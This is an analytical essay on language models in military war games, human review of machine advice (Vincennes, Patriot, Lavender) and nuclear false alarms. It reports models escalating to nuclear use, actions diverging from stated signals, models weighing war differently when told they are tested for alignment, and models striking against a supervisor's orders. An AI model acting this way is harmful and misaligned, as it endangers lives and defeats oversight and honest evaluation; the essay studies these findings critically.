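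All five models escalated early on and tended to start arms races, and none brought tensions down over the course of a game. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models produced rare outbursts of violence or nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

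The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's framing affected them strongly. This kind of comparison is the most useful because a model's rate of escalation means little without knowing how often people would escalate in the same game. None of the other experiments described here included human players.

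In 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues had models respond to a military crisis in free text rather than choose from a list, and found that their answers were inconsistent. Free text is closer to how an officer would consult a model, but it makes consistency harder to measure, because answers that are worded differently can still give the same advice. "Hold fire" and "don't shoot yet" mean the same thing, for example, but "hold fire until dawn" may not.

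### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In the most detailed experiment so far, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

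Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (what they said they would do) and an action (what they did). They moved at the same time. They remembered the last five turns, and remembered for longer the times when the opponent had gone far beyond its signal. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from one by the strategist Herman Kahn. The models read only the options' descriptions, while the program used hidden values, some of which are listed below.

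| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces |
| 450 | Nuclear strike on a military target |
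| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning, with preparations for a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it led by five points. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

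Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The results of the 18 games between different models depended heavily on whether the scenario set a deadline.

| Model | No deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

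GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The median value of its highest action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's median was around 850 with or without a deadline, and it never went to all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy first strike.

Signals and actions matched about three-quarters of the time for GPT-5.2, slightly less often for Claude and half the time for Gemini. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but between 200 and 500 on the ladder, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Payne regards this as deliberate deception. He may be right, but his appendices are inconsistent about whether a model saw its opponent's current signal before choosing its own action. If it saw the signal only on the next turn, a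 false signal could damage the sender's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the current move.

The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance rose with the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts had raised the possibility.

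Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from this rule. In one game it chose 950 and in the other 725, and the program raised both to 1000. The second increase was the largest possible, from several tactical strikes to the destruction of cities. GPT-5.2 had signalled 725 on that turn and chosen 725, so its signal was accurate, although Payne describes the turn as a surprise attack exploiting a reputation for restraint.

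The ladder had eight concessions below zero, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them in roughly 658 choices (two per turn). Their mildest action was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which they chose 45 times. Nuclear threats usually failed to make opponents back down, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 actions at nuclear level.

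Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The instructions make it less puzzling. Each of the seven briefings included a warning that backing down or losing would be disastrous, or at least a serious strategic defeat. The scoring also took territory from whichever side did less, and had no penalty for civilian deaths. A state could lose much of its army and still win on territory. Even an all-out attack on the enemy's cities could win the game, unless both sides launched on the same turn.

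### What the 95% counts

The tournament's best-known result is a figure of 95%, which different writers have attached to different events. Payne himself uses it for two. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling (125 or above) in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, and at least one side did so in all 21. He also reports "tactical nuclear use", by which he means any action at 450 or above, in 20 of the 21 games. In the one game that never reached 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

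Calling this category "use" is misleading because it includes the options at 850 and 950, which are threats and preparations. If a model went from conventional fighting directly to threatening cities, the game would count as nuclear use even though neither side had fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three times when a state made such a threat without its full effect on territory, which under his rules means that neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, the number with an actual nuclear attack would be 17. His tables also include the results of accidents, so a game could be counted because the program turned a model's threat into a strike.

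Accounts of the study soon blurred these distinctions. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to signalling in the headline, to threats of nuclear strikes in the first sentence, and to tactical use in a quotation from Payne. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* turned the figure into 20 out of 21 matches in which at least one nuclear weapon was fired. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give 95% for signalling by at least one side, which Payne puts at 100%.

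The percentage of games that reach a given level also depends on how long the games last. Six of the 30 options are at 450 or above, so a player who chose at random would pick one of them a fifth of the time. In 11 turns, the average length of a deadline game, the probability that two such players would reach that level at least once is 1 − 0.8²², or more than 99%, which would make them look worse than the models. The models' rate per choice is lower. Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above that had a later turn in which to observe the response. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, these choices would make up about 11% of the total.

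### Are these war games at all?

Panda and Reddie object to treating games between language models as war games. They call it a "category error", because a war game is a way to study how people think under pressure, and games between models provide information about models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players and analyse notes. They also think Payne's work is more careful than the headlines about it, and he agrees that it mainly concerns "machine psychology".

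League and Dawson replied in War on the Rocks that war games do not require human players. They expect people and AI to make strategic decisions together, which would make the AI's tendencies a proper subject for study.

What these games are called matters less than what the sponsor wants to learn from them. Panda and Reddie are right about the most tempting misuse. Twenty-one games between chatbots are almost no help in predicting whether Red's president would use nuclear weapons. But if Blue's own staff plans to ask a language model for options during a crisis, the staff needs to know what that model tends to recommend, and games are a reasonable way to find out.

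### Four explanations for the escalation

Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of their training text. Strategists have written much more about threats, resolve and deterrence than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few explosions. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training text.

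This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The three models in Payne's tournament presumably learned from much of the same public writing, yet they behaved very differently, and GPT-5.2 also behaved differently from one kind of game to another. The training that follows pretraining probably matters too. Payne suggests that RLHF explains GPT-5.2's restraint, although Panda and Reddie describe him as suggesting nearly the opposite, that RLHF makes models escalate. In Rivera and colleagues' results, the one model without RLHF escalated most, which is consistent with Payne's suggestion.

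League and Dawson suspect that the goals designers assign to players contribute to escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the players set their own goals. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one state, Red, more tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

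This striking result rests on very little data. League and Dawson say they did "just a few runs each" and can't tell which explanation is right. If the true chance of nuclear war without an assigned goal were 30%, three runs in a row would still end without one about a third of the time. Their game also differed from Payne's because it let players write their own moves.

The list of moves is therefore a third possible cause. A third of Payne's 30 options are nuclear. Most of the peaceful ones are retreats by one side, and the list includes neither mutual concessions nor mediation by a third country, which would have made a compromise difficult. But League and Dawson's players reached nuclear use in free text, so it doesn't require a list. GPT-5.2 also played itself for 40 turns with Payne's options and never went beyond signalling, so the list alone isn't enough to cause nuclear use.

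Payne emphasises the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2. The model's own explanations support him, since on the last turn of one game it wrote that it was behind and had "no future turn to recover". However, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included a plot to overthrow the government and a first-strike scenario, in which a nuclear attack was expected and the briefing said that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the stakes instead of the deadline. Payne mentions earlier rounds in which it stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario without a deadline, but these are not among the nine open-ended games he reports. Deadlines also can't explain Claude's behaviour, since it escalated just as far without them.

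The four explanations can all be true at once. A model may have learned from its training text that leaders make threats when they have something to win, and so may make threats only when a prompt gives it something to win. In that case Panda and Reddie would be partly right, and so would League and Dawson.

### Turning escalation down

Whatever the cause, users may be able to reduce the escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They started from the peaceful scenario and ran each treatment ten times.

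| Treatment | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation made much less difference, about 8%. With the de-escalation prompt, the nations took no nuclear action in any of the ten runs. That is encouraging, but ten runs without nuclear action are compatible with a chance of nuclear use as high as 26% per game, by the same formula used for a run of wins in the island game.

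Lowering the temperature reduces escalation only if the model's most probable option is a peaceful one. In the earlier example, it made "strike" rarer because "wait" was more probable. If the two probabilities were swapped, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "strike" from 50% to 66%. Elbaum and Panter also describe work by Jensen and colleagues, who put 400 scenarios to seven models at a temperature of zero and still found large differences between them. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

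Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence supports a more modest claim, that easy changes to settings and prompts can make a large difference and that anyone testing a model should try them. They admit that their game doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a model that surrendered the island on the first day would get an excellent escalation score. Instructions may also fail when they matter most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

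### Civilian targets

An escalation score also gives little information about who gets hurt. Two air campaigns of equal intensity would receive the same points even if one hit airfields and the other hit hospitals. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) addressed this by counting attacks on civilian objects, which violate the legal principle of distinction between civilian and military targets, and by giving attacks a simulated value for harm to non-combatants.

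Drinkall ran 90 games in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per game and Gemini 0.90. The models' average tolerance for harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed the highest levels.

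Drinkall points out that choosing between models therefore also means choosing how much legal risk to accept. His results cover public models that pick targets from a written list, not systems that identify targets in images. These models were not adapted for military use, and a military version might do better or worse.

### One sentence about testing

Models may also behave differently when the prompt tells them they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026) tested this on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. "Alignment" here means how far an AI acts in line with human goals and values.

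Each model played the leader of a country deciding whether to start a full-scale war, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt forecast the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either low or high. Every model judged each of the 32 combinations ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The models made 12,800 judgements in total.

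The sentence cut average willingness to go to war from 20.72 to 7.29, and scores fell for all 20 models. The smallest fall was 5.41 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.83 to 0.06, which is practically a refusal ever to go to war.

Because every combination appeared equally often, Chupilkin could also measure how much each forecast affected the answers, for example by comparing the average score when success was likely with the average when it was unlikely. With the plain prompt, the probability of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 of the 20 models. With the added sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This change came mainly from a drop in the influence of the other forecasts. Relative to the spread of each model's scores, the weight on civilian victims hardly changed, while the weight on success and domestic support fell sharply.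 Military deaths and economic costs also counted for less.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, and his sentence was far blunter than anything in a normal prompt. But the result is a problem for anyone who certifies a model based on a safety test, since the same model may weigh a war differently in ordinary use. The opposite problem also exists. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine took part, however, once the same decision became a move in an academic game, and a staff officer in a real crisis would use neither prompt.

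### Why a thousand runs don't remove a model's bias

Running more games does not remove a language model's bias, just as repeating a combat simulation does not correct a wrong input. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher rests a thumb on the scale.

Suppose that experienced officers playing Red would use nuclear weapons in 5% of games, and that a particular model does so in 20%. After 100 runs, the model's rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. After 1,000 runs, the margin is about 2.5 points, but it lies around 20%. If *p* is the model's true rate, *b* its distance from the officers' rate and *n* the number of runs, the average squared error in estimating the officers' rate is

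*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

More runs shrink only the second term, which falls from 0.0016 after 100 runs to 0.00016 after 1,000. Because *b*² stays at 0.0225, the total falls by about 6%.

League and Dawson recommend using several models, which helps to reveal how much they differ. This removes the bias only if the models err in different directions, and they may well not, since they were trained on much of the same text. All 20 of Chupilkin's models reacted to his sentence in the same way. The models therefore have to be compared with something other than models. Famous crises are a poor choice, because a model trained on accounts of the Cuban missile crisis already has the information that Kennedy and Khrushchev found a way out. People playing the same new game are a better comparison.

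### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing experiments can't settle the dispute because they change several things at once. The nuclear game in which all nine models took part is a good example of changing only one, the language of the prompt. Its design also prevents earlier choices from affecting the comparison in the tenth round.

The same approach could work for goals, moves and deadlines. Researchers would write eight versions of one crisis, covering every combination of three choices: whether Red has an explicit goal, whether players choose moves from a list or write their own, and whether the game has a deadline at turn 12. The stakes and forces would stay the same. To score the free-text moves fairly, people who don't know which version they are reading would sort them into the same categories as the listed moves.

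With 75 runs of each version, a model would play 600 games. Half the versions have a goal, so researchers could compare the 300 games with a goal to the 300 without one. They could then divide the same 600 games differently to find the effects of the list and the deadline. If one of these three factors raised the rate of nuclear use from 20% to 30%, researchers would detect the increase about 80% of the time. Hundreds of runs take hours, according to League and Dawson, so an experiment of this size is manageable.

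The effect of training text has to be tested separately, because a prompt can't change what a model was trained on. Researchers could further train three copies of an open-weight model, one on writing about restraint and ending wars, one on the same amount of writing about threats and deterrence, and one on something unrelated. Each copy would then play the eight versions.

| Suspected cause | What the experiment should show if it is right |
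|---|---|
| Training text | The copy trained on restraint escalates less than the other two in most versions |
| Assigned goals | Nuclear use rises when Red has a goal, with or without a list or a deadline |
| List of moves | Players with the same goal escalate less when they can write freely |
| Deadline | The losing side escalates sharply near turn 12, but only when the game ends there |

The causes may also work only in combination. For example, a goal might raise nuclear use from 5% to 10% when players write freely, but from 10% to 60% when they choose from a list. An experiment that varied only one factor could easily miss this, and researchers would then treat two correct results as contradictory.

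Half the runs could also include a sentence like Chupilkin's, to check whether the findings hold when the prompt mentions a test. The expensive part is getting officers and diplomats to play at least two of the versions. Without human players, the experiment could show what makes a model escalate, but not whether it escalates more than a person in the same position.

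## Making human review of machine advice work

Armed forces that take AI advice in live operations usually promise that a person will approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The promise is reassuring only if that person catches the errors. In the island example, the software recommended scattering Blue's fighters partly because of port records that Red's hackers may have falsified. An officer reviewing that recommendation would need four things to notice:

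- Time. Blue's commander had forty minutes for one decision, but an analyst who approves targets may have dozens to get through in a shift.
- Independent information, such as a fresh photograph of the port. Rereading the port records would only confirm the false entries.
- Competence. She has to know what a port looks like when an invasion fleet is loading, and she must have judged such pictures recently without help.
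- Freedom to refuse. If her superiors ask her to justify every rejection but never an approval, she will soon approve nearly everything.

Trained people were in charge of the weapons in two sets of accidents, one in 1988 and one in 2003, and they failed for nearly opposite reasons.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the airliner's seven minutes in the air from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

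The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A sailor checking the aircraft's identity picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, though he picked it up only once. The airliner never sent that code. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor's equipment kept querying the airfield until someone moved its range setting by hand. The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered the airliner in the system as one.

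Aegis tracked the airliner climbing steadily to about 13,000 feet. But a petty officer repeatedly told the command team that it was descending and speeding up, and towards the end he was shouting. His console would have displayed the climb, and so would the console of the officer advising the captain on air threats. That officer passed the report on without looking at his console, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Medical experts suggested that the petty officer, certain that an F-14 was attacking, had perceived what fitted that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

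Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make the decision. He had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

Both senior officers who endorsed the inquiry supported Rogers, but they disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. Crowe had initially told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

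Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code, but the crew stopped looking at its data. Some writers treat this as a case of people overruling a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry doesn't support that account. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

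Crowe recommended displaying the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen the captain watched, and separating crucial data from the rest. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the defence secretary had announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

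A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one of the lost aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question the software. But in 30 days Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported as many false attacks as real ones.

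The operators also had little to check the software against. The transponder system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and some batteries had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained Patriot control officers mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on keeping Patriot crews vigilant, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

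A rule requiring a human to approve each shot would not have changed the outcome in either the Vincennes or the Patriot case. On the Vincennes, a better display might have saved the airliner, because the ship's computers already had the correct altitude. Training the crew to be more suspicious of their computer would have been useless or worse. A better display would not have helped the Patriot operators, because the label the software gave them was wrong. They needed evidence from outside the software and permission to hold fire, so the task force recommended more operator control, a repaired transponder system and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

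### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

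People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by arguing that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. That is plausible, but only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, so the top of the scale included few real experts. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake. People who were better at the task changed their answers less often after AI advice, about 18% of the time for those who got every practice round right, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

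In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

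Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. However, the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Cadets are also not yet officers, and they weren't tested in combat.

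### Rejecting good advice

The opposite mistake, rejecting sound advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion and can be just as deadly. If Patriot crews had distrusted every alert in 2003, they would have spared the two friendly aircraft, but they might also have let Iraqi missiles through.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion to AI advice far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The AI gave advice in about four out of nine rounds, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The results cover 516 trials, almost as many, so they seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

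Better evidence comes from studies that also measure how well the AI does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models.

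| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | *g* = +0.64 | *g* = +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever did better alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

AI helped people on average, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the shortfall would be 2.3 points in the earlier analysis and 3.5 in the later one. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its comparison with the better of the two alone uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Still, both analyses found the same pattern, though they share almost no studies.

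The averages combine two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software.

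An AI's higher test score is not enough reason for an armed force to remove the human reviewer. The experimenters could tell which was better because they had the right answers. A military staff facing a new enemy doesn't know whether earlier test scores still apply, and may learn of the AI's errors only from the reviewers who catch them.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

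The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to check each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

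Both accounts could be partly true. A commander who accepts lower confidence sends more wrong names to the reviewers, so the quality of their checks matters more. Logs of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would settle much of the dispute.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. (All these numbers are invented, including the share of errors that reviewers catch.)

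| | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers catch | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 80 | 20 |
| Total reviewing time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |

One person can do the quick review in a shift, but the careful review takes about 21 eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that promises careful review without adding staff will therefore either fall behind or end up with quick review. It may not be able to tell which from its records, because a reviewer who approved everything without looking would still be right 90% of the time.

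Careful reviewers may also reject some of the 900 good recommendations. If they reject 10%, they lose 90 good ones to stop 80 bad ones. That is well worth it if the recommendations are for strikes on houses, but it may not be if they are supply routes or warnings of incoming missiles.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment at Harvard, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, though participants disliked the designs that helped most. Horowitz and Kahn had everyone answer first, and many people still switched to wrong answers, so the method only reduces the problem. Reviewers also need something they can judge for themselves. An analyst can assess a picture of an aircraft, but can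 hardly form her own view of a name that software has picked out from millions of phone records.

The evidence that showing the software's uncertainty helps is weak, though the practice is popular with designers. The 2024 analysis found that displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such patterns don't establish cause. The cadets did respond sensibly to information about testing, switching in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

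The software's uncertainty may be more useful for deciding where reviewers should spend their time. Suppose the software in the invented example marks 200 recommendations as doubtful, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each doubtful recommendation and 20 seconds on each of the others need about 38 hours and miss 38 errors. If the marks are no better than chance, they miss 68 with the same work, so somebody has to test the marks first.

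Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into real X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, because people are known to miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in Nature that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found people make more automation-bias errors with a software aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Planting known errors among an AI's recommendations could help keep reviewers alert, and would also measure the share of errors they catch, which a headquarters otherwise has to guess. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The estimate is only reliable if the planted errors resemble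 real ones. In targeting, someone must also make certain that a planted target never reaches a pilot.

Giving the reviewer separate data is the measure the accidents support most strongly, though experiments support it less. A second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors would reduce the 20 that get through to 4, if the two make unrelated mistakes. If both read the same falsified port record, the second adds almost nothing. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review of research on automation bias found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, one analyst could check the port from photographs without seeing the software's forecast.

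Practice without the system is meant to prevent the loss of skill that the Army found among its Patriot officers. A 2025 study of Polish doctors gives some idea of how quickly skill can fade. After their clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. The doctors' patients or workload may also have changed, and the study didn't test whether regular practice would have prevented the decline. A military unit could test this by switching the software off for a day each month and comparing its reviewers' scores over time.

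## Handling warnings of attack and nuclear crises

An officer reviewing a report of incoming nuclear missiles may have less than ten minutes to assess it, whereas an analyst reviewing a list of targets can usually ask for another photograph. The officer might dismiss a real attack or help start a war over a false alarm. Declassified American records show fairly precisely what ended past false alarms, but Soviet ones are less well documented.

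### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, explains how the United States produced a warning. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars later tracked the missile. Because the two methods rely on different physics, something that causes an error in one is unlikely to cause an error in the other. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

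A missile launched from Soviet territory took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports how much warning different sensors gave by about 1970.

| What the sensors detect | Time left before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch from Soviet territory | 25–30 minutes |
| Northern radars detect the same missile | About 15 minutes |
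| Coastal radars detect a missile from a nearby submarine | 3–7 minutes |

In that time, officers could hold up to three conference calls. Duty officers at the command posts held the first, a missile display conference, to work out what the sensors had picked up. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined the second, a threat assessment conference. The president joined only the last, the missile attack conference.

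From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America, or about two of the latter a week. In the same period there were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

One of those four shows how little time a submarine launch left to respond. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo partly about the US nuclear war plan (the SIOP), White House military aide William Odom describes a call he received at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. One of three west-coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone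 Call* (2022).

### 9 November 1979: a test on the live screens

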